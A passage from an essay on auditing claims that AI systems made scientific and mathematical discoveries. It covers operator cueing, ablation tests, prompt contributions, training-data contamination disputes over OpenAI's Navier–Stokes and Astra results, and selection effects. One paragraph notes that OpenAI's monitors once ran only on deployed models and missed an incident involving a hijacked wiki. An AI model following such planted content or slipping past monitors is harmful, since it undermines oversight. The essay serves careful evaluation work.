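This curve is almost flat until the advice about temperature, then jumps at the cooling idea. The company's claim that the agent found the schedule on its own is therefore false for the run it announced. But the agent does find the schedule unaided in about one run in eight, and the company could truthfully announce that.

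The order of the hints can affect how much each one raises the success rate, so the auditor should also test the cooling hint by itself. A wrong hint of the same length and confidence, such as reversing the fans halfway, is a useful control. If the wrong hint also raises the success rate, the agent may have benefited from any push to try something unusual. If it lowers the rate, the agent tends to follow its operator, and the auditor should look more closely at the messages that happened to be right.

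### Clever Hans and the operator test

People can help a system in ways that can't be tested by deleting a sentence from the prompt. In Berlin in the early 1900s, a retired schoolteacher named Wilhelm von Osten exhibited a horse, Clever Hans, that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. A commission investigated in 1904 and found no trickery. Hans could often answer when von Osten was away and a stranger asked the questions, which seemed to rule out secret signals.

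The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then compared questions the questioner knew the answer to with questions nobody present knew the answer to. For an addition, one person whispered a number to the horse and another whispered a second number, so neither knew the sum. Hans was usually right when the questioner knew the answer and usually wrong when nobody did. He also did badly when he couldn't see the questioner. Pfungst worked out that people bent forward slightly after asking a question and straightened up when the taps reached the right number. Hans stopped tapping when he saw this movement. The questioners made it unknowingly, and Pfungst found it hard to suppress in himself.

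Replacing von Osten with a stranger proved little, because the stranger also knew the answers. For the same reason, an auditor who replaces the engineer should choose an operator who doesn't know the drying schedule. The questioner helped Hans only by signalling when to stop tapping. An operator gives an agent the same help by letting it continue after a bad schedule and ending the session after a good one, even if every message is bland.

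The replacement should know as much about ovens as the original engineer. Otherwise, a drop in the success rate may be due to the replacement's ignorance of ovens rather than ignorance of the answer. Both operators should have the same time, tools and maximum number of messages. The auditor should still read what the new operator writes, because a good oven engineer may think of the cooling step independently. In that case, a success would show that someone with ordinary expertise can think of the idea, but not that the agent did.

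Once a result is famous, most experts have heard of it. The auditor can then use a similar problem whose answer only the auditor knows, or replace the operator with a script that sends the same neutral message every hour and stops at a fixed time. The script keeps the system from picking up cues from an operator who knows the answer. If the problem was open when the work began, the original operator didn't know the answer but may have had a strong hunch, so the test compares operators who have the hunch with operators who don't.

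### Telling the model, the harness and the operator apart

Tian and Narayanan point out that a harness moves much of the researchers' effort into designing the search space, the evaluators and the workflow. Two more reruns can separate this contribution from the model's. One puts a weaker model in the same harness. The other puts the original model in a plain harness, with the same tools and computing budget but no advice or ready-made division of the problem.

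First Proof, a test of AI systems on unpublished research questions in mathematics, comes close to this design. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (Acuaviva and Acuaviva, 2026) describes its second batch, in which ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three academic harnesses received the same ten questions. Each system had one attempt under a fixed procedure, without further interaction. The organisers then released the solutions, costs, referee reports, logs and harness code. A full harness test would also require the plain system and the elaborate ones to use the same model.

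The oven example could produce any of the following patterns. The figures are invented success rates over 50 runs, and only the named item changes in each row.

| Arm | If the model supplied the idea | If the harness did | If the operator did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Bare prompt, no human messages | 76% | 74% | 12% |
| Operator who doesn't know the answer | 78% | 76% | 16% |
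| Weaker model | 14% | 70% | 66% |
| Plain harness | 72% | 10% | 70% |

With 50 runs, a system whose true success rate is 80 per cent will usually score between about 70 and 90 per cent, so the small differences are not evidence of a real change in performance. The large drops show what the result depended on. But before attributing a weaker model's failure to a lack of ideas, the auditor should give it an easy problem to check that it can operate the harness.

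Removing one source of help at a time can miss an idea that came from two sources. Suppose the harness has a standing instruction to consider schedules that go down as well as up, and the engineer also suggests cooling. Removing either leaves the other in place, so the success rate stays near 80 per cent both times and neither looks important. The auditor therefore needs another arm with a bare prompt, a plain harness and no messages. If success falls to 10 per cent, people supplied the idea through both the harness and the engineer's suggestion. In the opposite case, a result needs both a strong model and an expert operator, as with EURISKO and Lenat, and removing either one makes it fail.

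### The prompt behind Claude's protein designs

Anthropic's August 2026 study is a good case for these tests because the company published its prompts. Claude designed minibinders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target protein, and two outside companies made and tested them. Of 1,320 designs, 354 (27 per cent) bound to their targets, and 14 of the 15 targets had at least one design that worked. Anthropic puts the usual success rate at 10 to 15 per cent. It reports that after the initial prompt its staff approved requests such as network access, kept the infrastructure running and ordered the finished designs, but gave no scientific guidance.

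The initial prompt is about 30,000 tokens, or roughly 20,000 words. Anthropic calls it "an extensive protein design prompt" and kept it in the agent's context during the work. Claude also had access to the internet, a collection of papers on protein design and specialised design models already used in the field. The statement about human involvement therefore leaves out the largest human contribution to the run, though Anthropic discloses it in the same sentence.

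An auditor should treat the prompt as a long series of messages sent in advance, and label each passage in the same way. A deadline or a file format contains no information about how to bind a protein. Advice on which design model to use, or how to filter candidates, counts as a choice between routes. The name of a good binding site on a particular target would count as a key idea. These labels affect how to judge the work Anthropic credits to Claude, which includes choosing the site on each target, combining the design models and screening the candidates. Claude did all of this, but the claim that it chose the site is much stronger if the prompt contained only a request for a site than if it contained an explanation of how to recognise one.

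The natural rerun would cut the prompt to one page listing the targets, tools, budget and number of designs, then add the advice back in groups. Anthropic's announcement includes no such comparison. Its chemistry test used a two-sentence prompt, which is much closer to a bare one. Even that prompt named the standard steps for processing the signal, but any chemist would have known those steps, so naming them revealed little.

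Anthropic's staff also chose the sixteen targets. They mostly picked proteins from standard benchmarks so that they could compare the results with published ones, and added two newer targets to limit what Claude could borrow from earlier successes. They reported results for fifteen because one protein clumped together and gave inconclusive data. Claude had no part in deciding which proteins were worth binding, and Anthropic doesn't suggest otherwise.

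The study includes something like a test with a weaker model. When each model worked on all its targets in one session, Mythos Preview had a success rate of 26.7 per cent and the less capable Opus 4.8 had 22.6 per cent. With 30 designs for each of 13 reported targets, that is 104 binders against 88, each out of 390 designs, and the difference could easily be chance. Much of the success may have come from what both models were given, including the prompt, the design models and the computing, or both models may be good at the job. The small difference fits both explanations equally well. A much weaker model would separate them better.

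Giving Mythos Preview a separate session for each target raised the rate to 35.1 per cent. The narrower focus may not be the only reason, because the budget and the set of targets also changed. Each single-target session could use up to 2,500 hours of GPU time, while the joint session had 12,500 hours for all its targets, or less than 1,000 per target. The separate sessions also covered two targets that the joint ones did not.

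The most useful addition to the experiment would be a control arm without Claude, in which a simple script ran the same design models on the same targets with the same GPU time. Anthropic's comparison figure of 10 to 15 per cent comes from a public database of other campaigns, whose targets and budgets differed. If the script reached 25 per cent, most of the improvement would be due to the design models and the computing. The current evidence supports the narrower but still impressive claim that, with a long prompt, specialised tools and targets that people had chosen, Claude ran whole design campaigns without scientific help along the way, and more of its designs worked than is usual.

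### When mathematicians select, repair or guide

In mathematics, people often come in after the model has finished. Acuaviva and Acuaviva report five new results about Banach spaces, which are vector spaces with a notion of length, found with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Mathematicians proposed all five problems, and the two authors decided which outputs deserved attention, checked them and edited them. They write that no mathematician supplied the next lemma or chose how to use each intermediate observation. However, they could return to a problem, and partial outputs could inform later attempts. An auditor would ask whether a script passed on every partial output, which would add nothing, or a specialist passed on only the promising parts and so chose between routes.

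For four of the problems, the raw outputs were essentially correct apart from small errors, imprecise citations and steps that the model called immediate but that still needed checking. For the fifth, whose proof takes up about fifty pages in the paper, the model produced the right overall structure and most of the technical content, but it only sketched some parts and used some terms before defining them. Acuaviva and Acuaviva reorganised the argument and made the sketched parts precise.

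Whether this was editing or discovery depends on what the model's proof was missing. The original outputs are on the project's website, so an auditor can compare them with the printed proofs and label each change as a clerical edit, a correction, a missing argument or a new idea. The auditor could also give the unedited fifth proof to several other specialists. If they all complete it in much the same way, the model's version already contained the substance of the proof. There is also some evidence that nobody put the answer in the prompt. Antonio Acuaviva, who proposed the fifth problem, did not much expect the model to solve it, and the problem was somewhat outside his own background.

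Guidance during the work is harder to judge, because the word can cover anything from encouragement to the key idea. In December 2026, Google DeepMind released a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture by Cogentic, a team of AI agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4. The conjecture concerns number systems in which numbers can factor into primes in more than one way. The class group measures how far a system is from having unique factorization. Cohen and Lenstra predicted in 1984 that, for one family of these systems, the class group has, on average, exactly 2 elements x with 5x = 0. According to Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026), DeepMind describes the discovery and the later advances as Cogentic's work under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano.

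The paper has a section on the collaboration, which a Chinese news report, 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), describes in more detail. Cogentic first greatly improved a bound that had stood for 26 years, and then proved that the average is bounded. The human team pushed it to look for the exact value. Cogentic then showed that the average is greater than 1, and finally that it is 2. Pagano only then understood enough of the derivation to extract its central idea, which he generalised into a method for every odd prime and gave back to the agents. They used the method to find a new proof of a theorem from 1971, the results in a companion paper and a better bound for the prime 7.

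On this account, the push towards the exact value was a choice between routes and revealed very little, because the predicted value had been in print for 42 years and an exact average is the obvious goal after a bounded one. The proof of the main theorem therefore appears to be Cogentic's. The later results are joint work, because Pagano contributed a key idea, the general method, which he derived from Cogentic's proof. An auditor could test how much his method added by giving the agents the finished proof without it and asking for the same later results.

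The messages between rounds could still change the verdict on the main theorem. A decisive step in the proof was to pair each element x with a second element y and replace 5x = 0 with two simpler conditions, y = 2x and 2y = −x. Together these give 4x = −x, which is equivalent to the original condition, but they turn a problem of degree five into two linked problems of degree three. The proof ends with ergodic theory, the study of the long-run behaviour of moving systems. If somebody suggested the pairing or mentioned ergodic theory in those messages, the guidance included a key idea.

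Cogentic's records could help to settle this. According to 新智元, the system keeps a permanent ledger of lemmas its reviewing agents have verified and approaches that failed. An auditor could look up when the pair of conditions first appeared and read the human messages from the hours before. In the harness, the agents that assign work may not guess the answer or favour a route. This is a sensible precaution against steering by software, but the auditor would also have to check the instructions to the proving agents.

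In November, Google had released six other papers by Cogentic. 杨 (2026) reports in *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论* that, according to Google, the system worked from the original problem statements with no human mathematician involved. Those papers are evidence that Cogentic can prove new theorems without human guidance. They can't serve as the unguided arm of a test on Cohen–Lenstra, because they address different problems, which may have been easier for the system. That arm would require running Cogentic on only the statement of the conjecture, with a model trained before December 2026 and no web access, because the proof is now public.

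## Checking whether the answer was already available to the system

The log records hints that people type during a run, but not answers that the model learned in training. Before crediting a system with an idea, an auditor therefore has to check whether the idea was already available to it. In the varnish oven example, the key idea of letting the oven cool halfway could have reached the system in five ways.

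| Route | What happened in the oven example | What the system still had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Published answer | The model's training data included an old trade journal that describes the cooling step | Recall it |
| Published ingredients | One paper shows that a sealed surface traps solvent, and another that cooling delays sealing | Put the two together |
| Unpublished user data | An engineer at a rival firm worked out the step in a chatbot, whose maker trained the next model on the conversation | Recall it |
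| Prompt or retrieval | The operator attached a report that mentions the step, or the agent found one online | Read it |
| Bare knowledge that a solution exists | A rival announced a faster schedule without saying how it works | Everything, but the company now knows that the search is worth paying for |

A result can depend on information that reached the system by several routes, and some routes reduce the system's credit much more than others. A system that recalls a published answer has discovered nothing, though it may have saved someone weeks of searching the literature. Combining two published ideas can be a real discovery, and a lot of human research consists almost entirely of such combinations.

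### Published answers and published ingredients

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", as Landymore reported for the news site Futurism. The solutions were already in print. Thomas Bloom runs the website that listed the problems as open. Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash* reports his explanation that "open" meant only that he knew of no solution. Weil deleted the post, and OpenAI researchers acknowledged that the model had found existing papers.

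Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had "simply scraped answers off the internet". This is too dismissive, because a paper can settle one of these problems without mentioning Erdős, and finding it is useful work, though not the work that Weil claimed. Anyone who relies on a list to tell them a problem is open should ask who keeps the list and how they check it.

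Google's AI co-scientist, a group of language-model agents that proposes hypotheses, is a harder case. In February 2025 Google announced that the system had answered a question that José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had worked on for years. They wanted to know how the same small pieces of DNA, which travel between bacteria in virus-like particles, had reached so many bacterial species. The system proposed that the particles pick up tails from many different phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. A particle's tail determines which bacteria it can enter, so using different tails lets the DNA reach more species. Penadés's team had already reached the same conclusion in experiments it hadn't yet published.

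But the team had published a paper in 2023 showing that these pieces of DNA spread by taking tails from phages, and New Scientist reported in March 2025 that the system had received that paper. Penadés told the magazine that everything had already been published in separate pieces, and that the system had put them together. The system added the idea that the tails could come from phages of different species. That step has some value, but it is much smaller than the headlines about a decade of work in two days implied. Rerunning the system without the 2023 paper could measure how much smaller. The people who wrote the question also knew the answer, so the operator test from the previous section applies too.

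*All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) estimates how often AI-written research documents borrow from existing work without acknowledgement. Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to look for plagiarism in 50 such documents, whereas earlier studies had mostly asked reviewers how novel the ideas seemed. The experts found that 12 of the 50 (24 per cent) paraphrased the method of an existing paper or borrowed heavily from one without crediting it. Automatic plagiarism detectors were poor at catching this borrowing. With only 50 documents, the true rate for this kind of text could be anywhere from about 14 to 37 per cent. The experts could also count only the cases where they found the source.

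### Why it helps to know that a solution exists

Suppose a company has $10 million of computing to spend on 100 open problems, and one of them could be solved by a search costing $5 million. If the company divides the money equally, it spends $100,000 on each problem and solves none. If it hears that somebody has solved that one, it can spend $5 million on it and succeed. The operator has learned which problem to spend the money on, and that it's worth continuing when the first $1 million produces nothing, even though the model has received no mathematics.

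On 1 August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra, then an unreleased model, had solved ten open problems. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, gave the same ten to Anthropic's model Claude Fable and reported that it solved half of them within 24 hours, with a generic prompt and no internet access. thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes Alpöge's report and a remark by OpenAI's Noam Brown that the company had tried other major problems without success. Alpöge therefore started with a list that already excluded OpenAI's failures. Fable may have been able to solve those five problems months earlier, but nobody outside OpenAI knew which problems to give it.

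Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, compares this with computer security, where a rumour of an unpatched bug is now enough for someone to set agents looking for it. An auditor should put such rumours in the contribution record, with their dates and exact wording, because a few extra words can hint at the method. A rumour that somebody has solved a famous problem doesn't reveal how, but if the rumour is that they disproved it by adding an outside force, the operator knows to look for a counterexample rather than a proof, and what kind of counterexample.

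### The Navier–Stokes dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars from the Clay Mathematics Institute, is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down in a "blowup", where speeds grow without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that it can, along with a version checked in the proof language Lean.

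OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company reached its result. The company had been training a new model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, so they set groups of agents to work on all the open ones and on some easier problems. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. For Navier–Stokes, some groups received the versions of the problem that require a proof that flows stay smooth, and others received the versions that require a proof of breakdown.

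Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on an easier related problem, the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity (a fluid's internal friction), and found a blowup. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas and pass them between groups. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of around 10,000 agents had a proof. Checking it in Lean took another 17 hours. Willison calculates that the total output for all the problems would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price.

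Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working with Alpöge on closely related questions for about a year, privately and outside Alpöge's job at Anthropic. They started from a programme by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had produced blowups by pushing a fluid with a rough outside force. Buckmaster credits those two with the basic idea in the statement accompanying the pair's results on 7 September. He and Alpöge made the force smooth, with a great deal of help from Claude and from OpenAI's models in Codex. They had a blowup for the Euler equations on 15 August and a Lean check of it a week later. They put all their drafts into Codex throughout the project.

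On 6 September OpenAI's researchers told Buckmaster that their model had found a blowup for Navier–Stokes with a smooth force. He considered this "a bright red flag", because almost nobody else he knew of was taking that route, and he didn't think a model would arrive at it in a few days from the problem statement. He asked whether the model had been trained on the Codex sessions or had access to them. He was told that it did not look up user data. He asked again about training and got no answer. But he wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used the pair's data and was not accusing anyone.

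In its published response, OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before it was released, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. It adds that "while unlikely, we cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. It also acknowledges that the pair came first on the Euler equations with an outside force.

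The shared route is weaker evidence of a leak than Buckmaster suggests. The official problem statement allows a smooth outside force in both versions that ask for a breakdown, so any agent with that statement had permission to use one. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had also published their programme. Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on it, and Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem*, notes that OpenAI's paper acknowledges it. If agents without a leak would take this route half the time, and agents with a leak nine times in ten, then seeing agents take it would multiply the odds of a leak by only 1.8.

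Specialists could get stronger evidence by comparing the two proofs step by step, since both are now public. The pair's own contribution was to replace a rough force with a smooth one, so specialists could check whether OpenAI's proof smooths the force by the same unusual technique. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* describes the method for Navier–Stokes as similar to the pair's, whereas OpenAI says that the proofs differ significantly. A shared step that appears nowhere in the earlier literature would be hard to explain by a common published source, although two good mathematicians sometimes have the same idea independently.

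OpenAI also points out that its Euler result differs from the pair's because its blowup needs no outside force. One might expect a model that had drawn on the pair's drafts to produce their version first. However, Buckmaster mentions another unpublished result that he thinks suggests a path to a blowup without a force. The drafts may therefore have contained more than the theorems the pair released, so comparing the published theorems alone can't show whether the model drew on the drafts.

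The company's denial covers looking things up much better than it covers training. According to Popular AI, OpenAI may train on the content of personal ChatGPT and Codex accounts unless the user opts out, but excludes business products and its API by default. koutian (2026), in *your data never left your computer*, reports that OpenAI's Mark Chen has said the company uses de-identified user data to improve its models. De-identification would remove a mathematician's name, but not a lemma they had typed into Codex. The pair's work could therefore, in principle, have entered the training data. Whether it did depends on their account types and settings, and on when OpenAI collected the data. The model was still in training, and OpenAI switched its agents to a newer version during the run, so an auditor would need the collection dates for each version.

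OpenAI has a better case that its agents didn't retrieve the answer. They read a stored copy of the internet and finished two days before the pair published. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* cites Brown's statements that nobody looked at the pair's prompts and that the model ran on high-security computers without live web access. But Brown also said that OpenAI's monitors used to run only on deployed models, not during evaluations, and that no monitor caught an earlier incident involving a hijacked German wiki. The agents' logs would be better evidence of what they accessed than the intended security settings.

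OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed that the company started the effort because people online were saying Anthropic's models had solved a Millennium problem. The rumour was wrong, since the pair had solved only related problems. A false report that a solution exists can evidently lead people to one as effectively as a true report, if they believe it and the problem turns out to be solvable.

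It's less clear whether anyone at OpenAI heard more than the public rumour. Buckmaster writes that Alpöge had received tips that information about their progress had reached the company. OpenAI says it concentrated on Navier–Stokes because of the Euler solution, which is a good reason. If the Euler agents started with the others, they finished on 3 September or early on the 4th. On 3 September Buckmaster emailed a mathematician at OpenAI to say that the rumour was probably about him. He didn't name an equation, but he is known for work on fluids, so the recipient could have guessed. A dated record of the decision to move the agents would show whether it came before or after the email, and who took part.

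How much people contributed during the run is a separate question. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, had told Alpöge that the model produced the proof "with very little human input", which is a fair description of the mathematics but not of the project. Buckmaster says he was first told that the model had simply received the problem statement, and learned only during the call about the team, the easier problems, the prompt written with Codex and the amount of computing. OpenAI's published account includes most of this. By the labels in the previous section, moving agents to Navier–Stokes and encouraging different approaches were choices between routes. The Euler solution contained a lot of mathematics, but agents had produced it. Bubeck also says that nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics.

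The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI behaved afterwards. Buckmaster says Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed from authorship, and asked "Why would you ruin your career?" when Buckmaster threatened to go public. Bubeck denies ever asking to remove Alpöge from the pair's own work. He says they were discussing whether Buckmaster might lead a rewrite of OpenAI's proof, and he thought it would be inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to co-author it. He apologised for the remark about Buckmaster's career. Altman says everyone at OpenAI acted with integrity. This dispute matters for how companies should treat their users, but it is not evidence of what the model had learned.

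A published programme, a strong model and an enormous amount of computing can explain the public evidence without a leak. But OpenAI hasn't shown that there was no leak, and it holds nearly all the records that could show this. Voss (2026) reports in *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* that 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed an open letter three days after the announcement. The letter criticised AI companies for putting speed ahead of verification, attribution and passing on understanding.

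### The precursors of OpenAI's ten results

A month earlier, the argument had been about results that relied on published work. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* originally described Astra's ten problems as having seen "no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Within days, specialists reading the nearly 250-page paper found that two of the most exciting results depended on recent work.

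The first result concerns how densely balls can be packed in spaces of very many dimensions. The proof depends on an argument from a 2016 paper by Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, and a collaborator. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, Miller complains that OpenAI presented the argument as its own in its paper, and calls this effectively plagiarism.

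The second example is the first known non-sofic group. A group is a set of objects with a rule for combining any two of them, such as the rotations of a cube. It is sofic if every finite part of its multiplication table can be approximated as closely as desired by shuffles of a finite set. Since 1999 mathematicians had found no group without this property. The Alfréd Rényi Institute of Mathematics in Budapest (2026) describes the proof in enough detail to trace its main steps, which use expanders. These are networks so well connected that separating any large part requires cutting many links.

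| Step in the proof | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Break the approximating networks for certain groups into separate expanders | A theorem by Gábor Kun, a researcher at the institute |
| Show that a good approximation on a single expander puts strong conditions on related groups | Kun and Andreas Thom, of the Dresden University of Technology |
| Match the separate expanders and extract a single one, so that the second theorem applies | New in Astra's proof |
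| Choose a known group that violates those conditions | New in Astra's proof |

This is a real discovery that builds on two major published theorems, from 2016 and 2019. Thom called the new argument "creative and at the same time elementary". The institute says OpenAI's manuscript names both theorems as its principal inputs. Miller objects to what the paper left out, whereas the main problem with the non-sofic group result was the announcement. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, thinks OpenAI's mathematicians did their best to give credit in the paper, but that the company's publicity ignored the earlier work.

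OpenAI changed the sentence about a decade without progress. A spokesperson told Scientific American that the company took responsibility for the results' correctness, was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper. Most readers would take "no progress" to mean that the system started from where people had been stuck for ten years, when it actually started from theorems that had brought people much closer. OpenAI could still have defended the old sentence literally, since neither Kun nor Thom had produced a non-sofic group. An accurate sentence would include the nearest earlier results and what was still missing.

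A third result shows how common this pattern is. If two players play many copies of a game at once, their chance of winning every copy should shrink quickly as the number of copies grows. For games in which the players share quantum particles, the computer scientist Henry Yuen proved in 2016 that this chance shrinks at least slowly, and Astra proved that it shrinks exponentially. Yuen, quoted by thezvi, was gratified that the proof starts where his own paper left off. He had tried GPT-5.5 on the problem a month earlier without much success, which suggests that his paper wasn't enough for every model to find the proof.

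Thom later raised the question of user data too. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) reports that he and a colleague had spent months working in ChatGPT on the matching of expanders, the new step in Astra's proof. He asked two OpenAI researchers whether those conversations had entered the training data and whether the system could access them. He received a one-line reply that this did not happen. After OpenAI gave a more careful answer on Navier–Stokes, Thom called the earlier one unjustifiably broad and, in hindsight, dishonest. He had turned off training on his chats on 29 June, but that does not cover earlier conversations. He was also surprised that Astra followed his approach, because most researchers favoured methods from quantum games.

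Thom doesn't claim to have proof. His published theorems already point to matching as the missing step, so a strong mathematician, human or not, might have worked on it for that reason alone. His case is easier to check than Buckmaster's because it depends on one short argument. He could give his conversations to a neutral specialist, who would look for features that appear in both the conversations and Astra's proof but nowhere in print. According to thezvi, Claude Fable has since also proved that non-sofic groups exist. Anthropic would not normally have had Thom's ChatGPT conversations, so if Fable found the same matching argument without seeing Astra's proof, the conversations were probably not needed to find it.

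### Tests for contamination and what they miss

None of the available tests covers all five routes. A clean result from any of them leaves specific possibilities open.

| Test | What may still have happened if it finds nothing |
|---|---|
| Specialists trace each step through the literature | The idea came from another field or language, or from something nobody published |
| The system faces problems posed after its training cutoff | An old paper already contained the answer in other words, or the developer updated the model after the stated date |
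| A model trained only on old texts finds the answer | The testers, who knew the answer, revealed it through the prompt or the choice of texts |
| Someone searches the training data | The data contained a paraphrase, or text that another model wrote after seeing the answer |
| Researchers plant marker strings in their drafts | The developer removed the marker and kept the mathematics |
| Outsiders read the logs | The model learned the answer before the run began |
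| Another company's model repeats the result | Both models had read the same source, or the testers' knowledge that the problem was solvable helped |

Most of what is known about the ten results came from literature tracing, which needs no cooperation from the company. The auditor divides the proof into steps and gives each to someone who works on that kind of argument. The method is limited by the number of fields one person can know. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen asks to hear from experts who find the key calculations familiar, because he can't tell whether they are new. He also complains that the paper explains routine steps at length and introduces its most important one without emphasis, which makes tracing harder. A report on a trace should list the fields of the people who took part, so that readers can see which fields were missing.

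A system is less likely to have seen a published answer if the problem was posed after its training cutoff, and less likely still if nobody has published the problem anywhere. It may still have seen published results and methods that help solve the problem, but that is acceptable because human mathematicians have those too. The auditor has to find out the cutoff of the exact version that ran, including any later rounds of training, and turn off retrieval or restrict it to a copy of the web from before that date.

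Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, has proposed a similar test: whether a system trained only on what was known in 1911 could derive general relativity, Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. The answer would not be in the training data, provided the texts were dated correctly. A 1905 book reprinted in 1950 with a new introduction could spoil the test, and so could a scanned library catalogue with later entries. The data would contain many of the theory's ingredients, which is fair because Einstein had them too. He had published special relativity in 1905 and the basic idea linking gravity with acceleration in 1907, mathematicians had developed the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory.

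The testers' knowledge is harder to remove than the later books. They know that a better theory of gravity exists, that it uses curved geometry and that it took Einstein until 1915. A tester who asks for "a theory of gravity consistent with special relativity" has already chosen the problem for the model, and one who stops the run when the right equation appears has also selected the answer, as Clever Hans's questioners did for the horse. A fairer test would give the model many open questions from 1911, including some that led nowhere, and let physicists who cannot see which answers are historically correct choose the best proposals.

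Small models of this kind already exist. The Ranke-4B models, announced in December 2025, have four billion parameters and were trained from scratch on dated texts, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. They are far smaller than the systems that prove new theorems, and there is much less old text to train on. If such a model fails to find relativity, the reason may be its size, so the failure would not show that a modern model succeeds only by remembering.

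Outsiders have had to go to court to search an AI system's training data. According to techyes' *OpenAI accidentally erases potential evidence in training data lawsuit* (2024), lawyers for The New York Times and other newspapers spent more than 150 hours searching OpenAI's training data in a copyright case, and OpenAI's engineers then accidentally erased some of what they had found. Those lawyers were looking for articles whose exact wording they knew. A proof is harder to find, because someone can rewrite it with different symbols and in a different order without changing the idea. The auditor should therefore search for the unusual objects and combinations in the argument as well as for its sentences. The search should also cover any text that models generated from user conversations.

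Researchers who worry that a model will be trained on their drafts can plant a marker in them. They write 1,000 random sentences of the same form, put one in the drafts and keep the other 999 secret. Later, the company calculates how probable each sentence is under its new model. If the model wasn't trained on the drafts, the planted sentence has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first, so a first-place ranking is strong evidence that the drafts, or at least the part with the marker, entered the training data. It isn't evidence that the model used the mathematics in them. Repeating the sentence makes it easier for a model to memorise, but also easier for a filter to remove as junk.

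Logs are the best evidence of whether the answer reached the system through retrieval, prompts or rumours. For the ten results, OpenAI released a document in which the model reconstructs how each proof came together. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, Willison (2026) considers this a decent level of transparency but notes that the reasoning traces are unpublished, and wants to see the prompts. A reconstruction may explain the mathematics well, but a remembered argument can appear in it as a new insight without anyone noticing. An auditor needs the original traces and the list of pages the agents opened.

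Companies have reasons to refuse access, including their users' privacy and their own trade secrets, but the copyright litigation suggests that partial access is possible. According to the National Law Review, the newspapers first asked for 120 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million, then proposed to hand over only those matching a keyword search. An audit of one discovery could require far fewer. With the users' permission, a neutral examiner could take Buckmaster's and Alpöge's accounts and establish which conversations were eligible for training, whether any entered a dataset, and which versions of the model used that dataset. If the company has kept those records, it can give a specific answer. If it hasn't, "we did not look at your data" may be true, but it doesn't establish whether the model was trained on that data.

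## Counting attempts, selections and alternative choices

A complete log of one run can still mislead if people ran the system many times and kept only that log. An auditor also needs the attempt count, which is the number of problems, runs and candidate outputs from which someone selected the reported result. Suppose a system solves 1 per cent of the problems it tries. The chance that it fails 300 independent tries is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so it has about a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. The same selection can happen when the tries come from unconnected people. If 300 people each give a chatbot one open problem and only those who succeed post about it, everyone else sees only the successes and the chatbot looks more capable than it is, even though nobody has hidden anything.

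The varnish company needs far fewer runs. Its agent found the oven schedule unaided in 12 per cent of runs, so 24 runs give the company the same 95 per cent chance of at least one unaided success to announce.

Failed attempts don't make a machine-checked proof less correct, so they matter only for claims about the system's ability and the result's cost. But they can remove the reason to believe a statistical finding. Scientists commonly call a finding significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong no more than 5 per cent of the time. If a system runs 20 independent tests of ideas that are all wrong, it has a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one significant finding. Readers of a paper that reports only that finding can't tell it from a real effect.

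### Success rates with the failures included

In a 2026 lecture, the mathematician Terence Tao complained that in AI mathematics "successes are announced and failures are not." Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) set out to count both in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the open problems on his website for their interest and difficulty. Five models each got one attempt at every conjecture, with a budget of $300, no internet access and no human help. Only a proof or disproof in Lean counted. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, and the other four models solved none.

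Adamczewski and Bloom also gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets. Across all its attempts it solved five conjectures.

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| #74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| #126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
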